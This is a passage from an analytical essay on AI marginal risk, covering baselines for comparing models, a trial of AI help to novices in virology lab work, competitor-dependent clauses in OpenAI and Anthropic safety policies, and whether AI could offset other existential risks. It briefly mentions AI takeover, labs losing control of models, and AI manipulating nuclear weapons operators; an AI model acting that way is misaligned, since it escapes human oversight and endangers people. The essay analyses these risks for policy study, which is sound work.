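Step 4 requires choosing a baseline, and that choice can determine the answer before anyone collects evidence. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), a report on a meeting at Columbia University, summarises a related policy brief that names two possible baselines, closed models and pre-existing technologies. An open model might add a lot compared with web search but almost nothing compared with a closed model whose safeguards are easy to get around.

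Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples, one of which was the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had Metasploit, a free hacking toolkit, and fuzzing tools, which feed a program unexpected input until something breaks. Defenders could use the same tools, and language models had widened the coverage of a popular fuzzer. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models, and judged the marginal risk low.

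The other example was fake sexual images of real people. These also existed before open models, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had already produced over 100,000 of them. But open models let people without any skill make images of a specific person, and many of the models run on a phone. In this case the researchers found a considerable marginal risk. An existing harm can get much worse, so assessing a model's marginal risk requires checking how many people could already cause the harm, and how easily.

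They then checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They noted that this doesn't make the studies wrong, but the studies don't show, on their own, that open models increase the danger.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk involving software flaws to be "low" in February 2024, two and a half years before OpenAI's announcement about Astra. The announcement doesn't refute their finding, because it concerned a closed model and a wider set of cyber skills, but the "low" rating is no longer reliable. Marginal risk depends on the model and the time, and Kapoor and colleagues wrote that it would change as models and defences did.

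They also noted that the procedure gives no way to weigh marginal risk against benefits or against the harm of not releasing a model, and that it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. They explicitly set aside scenarios in which AI takes over, an omission that matters a great deal for existential risk. A terrorist with a chatbot can be compared to a terrorist with a search engine, but an AI takeover has no counterpart in a world without AI, so its marginal risk relative to that world is the whole risk.

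### A trial that measures substitution

For misuse by beginners, researchers can measure the effect of substitution directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The tasks modelled the process of building a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned participants access to either the web alone or the web plus the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They had the models' safety classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests, switched off.

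This trial tests substitution because the control group did the activity that the model replaces. Random assignment also removes the guesswork about benchmarks and displaced miles that the robotaxi estimates required, at least for the people in the trial.

The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the web (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79. Because only nine people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are consistent with AI making beginners much less likely to succeed, more than doubling their chances, or anything in between.

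Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes, assuming rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its failure to find a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

Other results suggest that AI helped modestly. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success at a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is that replacing web search with a mid-2025 model made a beginner somewhat more capable, and a much larger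 effect is unlikely.

These results can't be applied directly to later models. Participants had trouble assembling DNA partly because the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials, and better models could fix those errors. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that already make fewer of them, and warn against reading their result as an estimate of the worst case. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in skills that people learn by watching and practising. A more knowledgeable model may not help as much with those. The trial also didn't test whether models help people obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

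The trial does give a reason to doubt that test scores predict real danger. The models had done well on written biology tests, and forecasters expected them to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no such increase. That would be a reason to repeat the trial with each generation of models rather than assume the next result.

Beginners in a laboratory differ from passengers in a taxi in two ways that limit how much good substitution could do, even with a perfect model. A robotaxi passenger isn't also driving, but someone a model refuses to help can go back to the search engine, so a well-guarded model can't reduce the risk from a determined user far below what it was before. The trial also provides no evidence about people who would try only with a model. Any attempts they made would add to the total without replacing earlier ones.

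### Replacing an earlier model

Most people who start using a new frontier model today were already using an older one, which changes the baseline. The new model may add a serious hazard compared with a library but almost none compared with last spring's model.

European rules already allow this kind of comparison. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety duties that a company can follow to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, these duties matter only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Some of them don't apply when a model is "similarly safe or safer". The developer of such a model need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose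 AI Code of Practice* says a company can skip independent outside evaluation only if it can demonstrate that its model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply with the code, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

This is a sensible use of an earlier model as a baseline, because the reference model has passed a test. A regulator who has examined one model thoroughly learns little from repeating everything on a near-copy. The weak point is showing that two models are similar. Companies do this partly with comparable scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI, but the laboratory trial found a wide gap between such scores and what people could do with a model. Small differences can also add up. If model B resembles A, and C resembles B, C may not resemble A very much. The exemption avoids this problem only if the reference model had the full evaluation itself, rather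 than qualifying by comparison with an older one.

### Replacing a rival's model

The companies' own policies allow a different comparison, with a competitor's model that may not have passed any test. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it announced that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

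Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line and asked Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, for comment. The conditions are better than nothing, especially the public announcement. But the condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet once a rival has released a dangerous model, because the overall risk is already higher and a weaker safeguard at OpenAI adds less to it. And if OpenAI only has to be more careful than the least careful developer, each newcomer that is even less careful lowers the standard for OpenAI.

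The clause may change soon, because Axios reported that by 18 August OpenAI was rewriting the framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) had described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the old Responsible Scaling Policy listed the protections needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability, along with a commitment to pause. Anthropic replaced this in version 3.0, which has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. The version in force since 8 July 2026, numbered 3.4, keeps the appendix. It covers three situations:

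- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can.
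- If one competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could afford to copy, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" here means past the threshold for automated AI research. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report from November that Anthropic has activated part of the policy. If that part is the research threshold, these commitments now apply.

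The list includes no specific duty for Anthropic to delay when competitors are close behind and their protections are weak, which is also when pausing would hurt it most. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* slightly overstates this in reporting that Anthropic said it would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better. The company dropped the obligation to pause, but Anthropic (2026) made explicit in version 3.1 that it may still do so whenever it sees fit. It now writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that the appendix doesn't cover. The option to pause is worth much less to outsiders than an obligation, since they can't tell in advance whether the company will use it.

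The policy also has a formal procedure for marginal risk analysis, which Anthropic defines as arguing that its own risks are "relatively lower when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems." If Anthropic judges industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly on this basis, it must describe how its models compare with competitors', any benefits, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. When the argument plays a major part, the chief executive can't approve the risk report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total.

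### "If we do not release it, others will"

These clauses rest on an argument that people have made about many dangerous products. A developer says that a competitor has an equally dangerous model, or soon will, so anyone who would misuse the developer's model could use the competitor's. It concludes that its release adds almost nothing to the danger, and that holding back would lose it customers and influence to a company that cares less about safety. Anthropic emphasizes the last step. It argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. In the July text, Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

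The argument is correct when a rival has already published its model's weights, because it can't recall them, and a second company that offers the same abilities behind a filter gives a criminal nothing new. The argument is much less convincing when the rival's model is closed, because its owner can still withdraw it or improve its safeguards, and even less convincing when the rival hasn't released anything yet.

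The argument fails when every developer uses it. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and criminals need only one of them to raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by 3 percentage points. Each company assumes the other two will release theirs and concludes that its own release adds no risk, so all three release. The three marginal risks add up to zero, but together the releases raise the risk by 3 points, which the companies could have avoided by agreeing not to release.

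The important word in Anthropic's definition is "unavoidably". The others can't avoid the risk each company creates, but the three together could, and the risk looks unavoidable partly because each company expects the others to reason this way. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz mocked this reasoning as the excuse that the other side started it. He also notes that Anthropic presents its recommendations for the whole industry as what it would take to keep everyone safe, and concludes that anything less from Anthropic itself must fall short of that. I think his logic is right, but it doesn't follow that a lone pause would make the world safer.

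Another problem, which gets less attention, is that the argument only covers dangers that are as great with one model as with five. The risk of an accident grows with each company that builds one. If each of five companies independently runs a 1% chance a year of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one of them does is about 4.9%. The fifth company adds nearly a full percentage point, and the recklessness of the other four doesn't excuse that. So a company might fairly point to its rivals when the question is whether a terrorist could use its chatbot, but it can't use the same defence for what its own systems might do during training.

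A more charitable version of the argument is closer to the one for self-driving cars. If a careful company's model draws users away from a careless company's, it replaces something dangerous, and S can be large. This works for accidents in ordinary use, since most people will choose the better product and won't mind if it is also safer. The argument hardly applies to deliberate misuse, because people who intend harm will pick whichever model refuses least.

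### The moving baseline

Comparing each model with the last one also allows small increases to add up. Let R be the yearly risk at the start, and suppose that each release raises it by 20% over the one before. After n releases the risk is

R × 1.2ⁿ

After ten releases, the risk is about 6.2 times R, though an assessor who compared each release only with the one before it would have seen just a 20% increase each time. If the starting risk is 0.1% a year, the first release adds 0.02 percentage points and the tenth adds about 0.10, slightly more than the starting risk.

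It makes no difference whether one company makes all ten releases or two companies take turns, each comparing its new model with the other's latest. In the second case both can say truthfully that they never went more than 20% beyond what was already available. Nor does it help much to limit the percentage points that a release may add. If every release adds 0.02 points, ten of them still triple the starting risk. (The 20% is invented, and a release with better safeguards could bring the risk down.)

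A fixed baseline would catch this. If a rule capped risk at twice its starting level, the fourth release would break it, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. Both companies use fixed baselines in parts of their policies. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives beginners meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons compares a team that has the model with one that has only the best AI models of 2023.

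But the thresholds only determine when a company needs strong safeguards. OpenAI's clause on adjusting its requirements and Anthropic's appendix still allow the required strength to depend on competitors, so the baseline starts moving again.

A limit on each release also doesn't control how often releases happen. The tenfold sequence takes five years with a release every six months, but less than two years with a release every two months, which gives everyone else much less time to prepare defences. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun to treat pace as a separate problem. In a roadmap dated 19 October, the company wrote that policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to address the pace of development.

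Fixed baselines also have drawbacks. A company can't use them to work out what difference its next decision makes, which is a reasonable question when a rival's model is already on sale. They also get harder to observe each year. To give their control group a web without AI, Hong and colleagues had to block chatbots and AI search summaries on the participants' devices and on the network, and 4 of the 76 still reported using AI occasionally. Anyone repeating the comparison in 2030 will have to reconstruct a way of working that most participants may barely remember.

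## Which existing dangers could advanced AI reduce, and what is the evidence?

Frontier models replace little work that could have killed many people at once, so the claim that they make the world safer depends mostly on their protecting people from existing dangers. People who make this claim are usually talking about a future system. Bostrom, for example, means a superintelligence that does what people want. He says it could help protect against war and bioweapons, and could help governments see the likely consequences of decisions that affect the whole world. He mentions these benefits in passing and doesn't argue for them.

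In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs in millions of copies and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that it would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, enough to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease. He also expects it to make climate change much cheaper to deal with. But he sees "no strong reason" to think that AI will favour peace, because it can help both sides in a conflict.

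In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract guests' arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. Five guests argued that humanity already faces nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, that advanced AI could solve such problems, and that AI is therefore more likely to prevent humanity's self-destruction than to cause it. The paper catalogues arguments without judging them, but this conclusion needs an estimate of both risks, because an AI that could solve every existing threat might still be more dangerous than all of them together. The argument also conflicts with a more common reason for optimism, given by ten guests, that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. If they are right, we can't count on superintelligence to prevent the next war.

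The best evidence that a technology protects people is a measured fall in harm, such as fewer fire deaths in homes with smoke alarms. A demonstrated capability is weaker evidence, since an alarm that works on a test bench may have no battery in someone's home. Projections of what a future system will do are weaker still, and they make up most of the evidence below.

### Natural pandemics

AI could shorten most steps in the response to a new infectious disease, from detecting the first cases to vaccinating people. Software that monitors hospital records and sewage samples could flag an unfamiliar illness sooner. Models could then help scientists identify the pathogen, design vaccines and pick the most promising ones to test. AI can also help plan trials, manufacturing and distribution, but trial participants' bodies still need time to respond to a vaccine, and factories still need time to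 produce it.

Amodei expects large gains because he thinks a few discoveries drive most progress in biology, and a shortage of talent holds them back more than a shortage of equipment. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in the 1980s as part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He is more cautious about the later steps. He thinks approval of the first mRNA COVID vaccines, which took nine months by his count, should have taken about two, but cells still need time to grow however intelligent the AI is.

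These benefits are all projections. Amodei admits that his list of future cures is "not based on any rigorous methodology", and he runs a company that sells AI. His best example of something AI has already done is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize. AlphaFold shows that AI can help with one hard step of drug research, but it is a specialised tool, and vaccinating a population takes much more work than predicting a protein's shape.

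Governments have only begun to build the other defences. In *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American policy panel, calls for investment in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures. The panel evidently thinks these defences are promising, but a call for investment is not evidence of how many infections they would prevent.

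Better vaccines could save millions of people from natural pandemics without changing existential risk much. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an online post about a forecasting tournament, gives two groups' median estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100. Specialists in biological risk put it at 0.01% from natural pathogens and 1% from engineered ones. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.0018% and 0.01%. The specialists' estimate for engineered pathogens is a hundred times higher, but both groups consider engineered pathogens the greater danger. Amodei's most confident prediction therefore concerns natural pathogens, the smaller part of the existential risk from disease.

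### Engineered pandemics

The same vaccines and early warnings would help against a deliberate biological attack. But the biological knowledge that lets a model help design a vaccine may also let it help an attacker, so advanced AI could increase this danger as well as reduce it.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues that the people able to release a plague have rarely wanted to. Trained virologists tend to have careers to lose, and people who want to kill strangers tend to lack the skill and patience. A model that coached such a person through the work would remove part of this protection. Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The laboratory trial in which beginners used models from the same year is compatible with a doubling but gives little support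 to a tripling.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that being able to use a model for an attack doesn't make anyone want to. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, makes much the same point in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, saying that "most people don't want to do terrorism". Amodei replies that motives change and that a single exception is enough. Both points seem right, so any estimate of the risk depends on guesses about a very small number of people.

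Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, collected such guesses for the Forecasting Research Institute. Their panel had 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, of whom 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory work, and 22 superforecasters. Each estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then gave new estimates on the assumption that AI had reached various capabilities, with and without safeguards. A summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the median expert's answers:

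| Assumption | Risk in 2028 | Risk over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | 11.8% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 3.9% |

(The last column is my arithmetic, not a forecast. The superforecasters' answers to the capability questions were similar.)

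Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their strongest models' weights private and stop users from tricking the models into giving forbidden help, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic genes to screen their customers and orders. According to the median expert, these measures would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added.

That is encouraging, but it isn't protection in the sense of P, because the safeguards mostly contain a danger that AI created and the forecast with safeguards is still slightly above the baseline. Gene screening would also work without AI. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the 1918 flu sequence, so governments could reduce the risk with a screening law whatever happens to frontier models.

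The forecasts were out of date almost immediately. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but a test by the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, showed that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The 0.3% baseline therefore came from people who mostly underestimated AI's abilities by years.

The true risk isn't necessarily 1.5% a year now. An expert who learns that a model has passed the test might conclude that the test was easier than it looked, and the laboratory trial gives some reason to think so. Also, someone making a conditional forecast who is asked to imagine AI passing a hard test early will probably imagine faster progress in the rest of AI too, so the extra 1.2 points may not all come from the skill the test measures.

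*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* similarly estimates that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This assumes that AI enables another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The added risk amounts to 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The estimate combines historical cases with expert judgement, so it partly depends on what biosecurity experts already believe.

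Specialists also disagree on how close the danger is. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) states that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the engineering of a pathogen. A month later RAND, an American research institute, recommended nine measures against AI-enabled attacks, but the recommendations' lead author said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed." The two statements are compatible, because a beginner could get useful guidance at every stage and still fail to produce a pathogen.

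### Cyberattacks on essential systems

Hospitals, banks and power companies run on software with undiscovered flaws. An AI model could read the code, find a flaw, confirm it by making the program fail, write a repair and check that the repair breaks nothing else. The operator then has to install the repair. An attacker can use the same model to find and confirm a flaw, then write a tool to break in instead of a repair.

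AI systems can find and fix software flaws that attackers could otherwise exploit. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished a contest in which AI systems searched open-source software for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of these and fixed 43, and they also found 18 real flaws. But a contest can't show whether hospitals and power companies are now hacked less often.

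There have been real attacks besides the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei writes that AI-led attacks have already happened on a large scale, some of them for state-sponsored espionage. The Free Press Journal's *Biological risks may soon follow* describes a later post in which he cites Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview as proof that frontier models pose "very real risks" to cybersecurity and could disrupt financial systems and critical infrastructure.

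We can't yet conclude that attackers have gained more than defenders, because successful attacks make the news, while flaws fixed before anyone exploits them leave hardly any trace. Settling the question would require comparing the rates of successful break-ins at similar organisations with and without AI defences. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret if attackers moved on to the easier targets.

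Amodei is more hopeful about defending against cyberattacks than against biological attacks. He thinks that with enough investment, cyber defence might keep up with attack or even overtake it, and that cyberattacks are much less likely than biological attacks to kill large numbers of people.

### What decides whether attack or defence gains more

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have a probability p of finding any one of them. The defender repairs everything he finds. The attacker can use the flaws that he has found and the defender has missed:

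U = 100 × p × (1 − p)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find the same share of them. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders miss. If each side finds 10%, attackers can use 9 flaws on average. If better AI raises the share to 50%, they can use 25. At 90% the number falls back to 9, and at 99% it is about 1. Better AI could therefore make software more dangerous before eventually making it much safer. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* describes this pattern in simple models of software attacks and ground invasions, in which growing investment favours attack at low levels and defence at high ones. No one knows what share of the flaws each side finds in the software that runs the world's hospitals or power grids.

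The formula also assumes that defenders repair a flaw as soon as they find it. In practice someone has to write the repair, test it and install it on every machine, and a power company can't restart its control system whenever it likes. Publishing a repair can also help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong. If AI speeds up the search for flaws but not the repairs, defenders end up with a long list of flaws they know about but haven't repaired.

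An AI company can help cyber defenders by giving vetted ones a new model before it goes on sale. How much this helps depends on how fast they can repair the flaws they find. Suppose a group of defenders finds 3,000 serious flaws on the first day and can repair 20 a day. With 60 days of early access they fix 1,200, and 1,800 are still open when everyone else gets the model. That is better than no head start, but more repair staff might help them as much as a longer one. The head start also ends early if a rival releases an equally capable model, and it does little for a small water company that isn't given early access or has nobody to install the repairs.

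Time matters even more in biology. If infections double every week and doctors notice the outbreak at 100 cases, a vaccine that takes two months to reach people will arrive after about 38,000 infections. One that takes nine months will arrive long after the virus has run out of people to infect. Distancing and masks would slow the spread, but as long as infections double weekly, each week saved halves the number of people infected before the vaccine arrives. If AI sped up only the vaccine's design, and trials and manufacturing took as long as before, the benefit would be small.

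Amodei expects little from biological defence in the near future, mainly because a pathogen spreads by itself, while a government has to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. RAND's specialists tend to agree. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises an August 2025 report in which Casey Aveggio and colleagues concluded that biology currently favours the attacker.

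Some defences, such as better masks and ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the air, would work before anyone had identified the pathogen. They could change the balance between attackers and defenders, but somebody has to pay for them every year, even when there is no attack, whereas an attacker pays only once. Public funding may be falling. The forum post *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic* reports proposed cuts to American biodefence, including $100 million from Project BioShield, which buys finished countermeasures. Even if an AI designs a vaccine, somebody has to buy it before it can protect people.

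Cost also affects which precautions AI companies take. Amodei writes that Anthropic's filters against biological misuse account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. He worries that competitors will leave such filters out to save money.

### Nuclear and great-power war

Wars can begin because leaders misjudge how strong the other side is or what it intends. Bostrom doesn't spell out how a superintelligence would help, but it might estimate how a war would end, look for terms that both governments prefer to fighting, and check satellite images for violations. Both governments would have to trust the same advice, and the Chinese government would have little reason to trust an adviser built in California. A superintelligence might find a way round that, perhaps by making its reasoning easy to check, but this is pure projection.

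Amodei describes how AI might increase the danger of nuclear war. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects the other to survive a first strike and hit back. Powerful AI might learn to locate and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He isn't sure that any of this is feasible. Even if none of it is, a government that suspects its rival of having such an AI has a reason to launch its missiles before it loses them.

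AI could reduce the danger of nuclear war through better advice and increase it by weakening deterrence, and there is no good way to say which effect matters more. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement addresses the most direct danger, a machine that launches missiles, but doesn't stop either side from using AI to hunt submarines.

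Even if AI greatly reduced the risk of nuclear war, the effect would be almost impossible to observe. If the yearly risk were 1%, the chance of a decade without nuclear war would be about 90%. If AI halved the risk, the chance would be about 95%. A decade without nuclear war would therefore be very weak evidence that AI had helped.

### Climate change

In the proposed mechanism for reducing climate change, AI speeds up research on clean energy, carbon removal and lab-grown meat until they become cheaper than what they replace. Emissions fall only once countries adopt these technologies, which they can do without giving up growth. Amodei concedes that technology isn't the only obstacle, and elsewhere in the same essay he says that regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power even though it works well. Better turbines would likewise do little to help a wind farm delayed by permits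 and politics.

AI could also add to emissions through the electricity it uses and, even more, through economic growth. Amodei has suggested that growth of 10% to 20% a year may be possible. At 10%, the economy doubles in a little over seven years, so emissions per unit of output would have to halve in that time to keep total emissions level. An AI as capable as the one he imagines might make that achievable by developing clean technology, but it would also drive the growth, and nothing guarantees that the clean technology would spread faster.

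### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

Protecting Earth from an asteroid requires finding it, calculating its orbit and pushing it off course. AI could pick out faint objects in telescope images and help plan a mission, but most of these tasks can already be done without frontier models. Astronomers have found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide, and none of those is due to hit in the next century. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbital period by about half an hour.

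There isn't much asteroid risk left for AI to remove. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs strikes about once in 100 million years, so even a perfect defence would lower the risk in any century by only about one in a million. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. If AI made such missions cheap, the risk of a deliberate impact might well exceed that of a natural one.

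A supervolcano can erupt with enough ash and sulphur to dim the sun and ruin harvests around the world. Nobody knows how to prevent such an eruption, and two of the limits that Amodei describes for powerful AI, scarce data and chaotic systems, make it hard to predict. Scientists have never recorded one with instruments, so a model would have no direct measurements to learn from. AI could do more about the famine afterwards, by helping to develop food that grows with little sunlight and to plan its distribution. The same preparations would help after an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, so they may be worth more than the small risk of an eruption suggests. Governments would also need to build up stocks in advance.

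Four podcast guests in the catalogue by Koçak and colleagues had a different solution, in which machines carry life from Earth to other planets even if biological humans die out. This might preserve something of value, but it wouldn't prevent human extinction.

The table gives the likely direction of each danger on the evidence discussed here. "Down" means that advanced AI would probably reduce it.

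| Danger | Likely direction | Evidence for a reduction | Can the same capability raise the danger? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemics | Down | Projection, with a demonstrated capability in one step of research | Hardly, apart from its use in engineering pathogens | Weak to moderate |
| Engineered pandemics | Up without safeguards, close to level with them | Projection | Yes, by giving unskilled attackers expert help | Weak to moderate |
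| Cyberattacks on essential systems | Unclear, perhaps up and later down | Demonstrated capability | Yes, and real attacks have happened | Moderate for capability, weak for the net effect |
| Nuclear and great-power war | Unclear | Projection | Yes, by weakening deterrence | Very weak |
| Climate change | Down if clean technology outpaces growth | Projection | Yes, through growth and electricity use | Weak |
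| Asteroids | Slightly down, from a tiny baseline | Projection for AI, though deflection works without it | Yes, if someone misuses deflection | Weak |
| Supervolcanoes | Almost no change in eruptions, perhaps fewer deaths from famine | Projection | Not obviously | Very weak |

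## How much protection would offset the risk that AI adds?

Suppose that advanced AI would eventually reduce several of these dangers. That isn't yet a reason to build it, because building it is dangerous too. Three quantities are enough to compare the two:

- s is the existential risk over the next century from everything except AI.
- p is the transition risk from AI, the probability that creating superintelligence ends in an existential catastrophe.
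- e is the share of s that AI removes if it goes well. If e is 1, AI ends every other danger, and if e is 0, it makes no difference to them.

Without AI, humanity gets through the century with probability 1 − s. With AI, it first has to get through the transition, and then through whatever is left of the other dangers, which is s(1 − e). The probability of surviving both is

(1 − p) × (1 − s(1 − e))

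(This treats the two as independent, and assumes that the transition comes early enough for AI to offer protection for nearly the whole century.) Setting this equal to 1 − s and solving for p gives the largest transition risk that leaves humanity no worse off:

p = se / (1 − s(1 − e))

If the other dangers add up to 8% and AI would end them all, the break-even transition risk is 8%. If AI would remove only half of the 8%, the break-even falls to 4% divided by 96%, or about 4.2%. If the other dangers add up to only 0.3%, the break-even is no more than 0.3%, even if AI would end them all.

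The same equation can be solved for the protection needed:

e = p(1 − s) / (s(1 − p))

If s, the combined risk from other dangers, is 8%, a transition risk of 2% requires AI to remove about 23% of that risk, and a transition risk of 5% requires it to remove about 61%. A transition risk of 10% would require it to remove 128%, which is impossible. Over a single century, no amount of protection can offset a transition risk greater than all the other risks combined.

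### Ord's estimates

The best-known numbers for the formula come from Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which gives his personal estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (roughly, AI whose goals conflict with ours) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers of human origin | 1 in 30 |
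| Other dangers of human origin, such as nanotechnology and dystopian regimes | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 |

If the dangers are independent, the combined risk from everything except AI is about 8.7% on Ord's numbers. Humanity then has a 91.3% chance of surviving the century without AI and at most a 90% chance with it. So AI slightly lowers the chance of survival even if it ends every other danger, and clearly lowers it, to 86%, if it ends only half of them.

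But Ord's numbers fit this formula badly. His 10% is the chance of an AI catastrophe this century, allowing for the chance that nobody builds such a system. If there were a 50% chance of anyone building one, p would be 20%. Ord also assumed in his estimate that people will work hard to make AI safe. His figures for the other dangers describe the future he expects, including AI, whereas s should describe a future without it. His 1 in 30 is too low to serve as s if he expected AI to help against pandemics, and too high if he expected it to help terrorists. In the second case, part of the 1 in 30 should count as risk that AI adds.

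In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord gives no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, mostly to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had moved that far. He says climate risk has fallen, since the worst emissions path now looks unlikely and scientists have narrowed the range of warming they expect from a given amount of carbon. He says nuclear risk has risen because of the war in Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race, and he calls the picture for pandemics and AI mixed. The changes in climate and nuclear risk hardly affect the break-even, because both risks contribute so little to s. Doubling the nuclear risk would add only a tenth of a percentage point to s.

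### The tournament's estimates

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the estimates for natural and engineered pathogens, gives much lower values. Its forecasts date from 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. If we add the median estimates for the two kinds of pathogen, an AI that ended all disease would offset a transition risk of about 1% for the specialists and about 0.012% for the superforecasters. The full break-even is higher for both groups because these sums leave out nuclear war and all other dangers, but the groups disagree widely about engineered pathogens, which Ord ranks as the greatest danger after AI.

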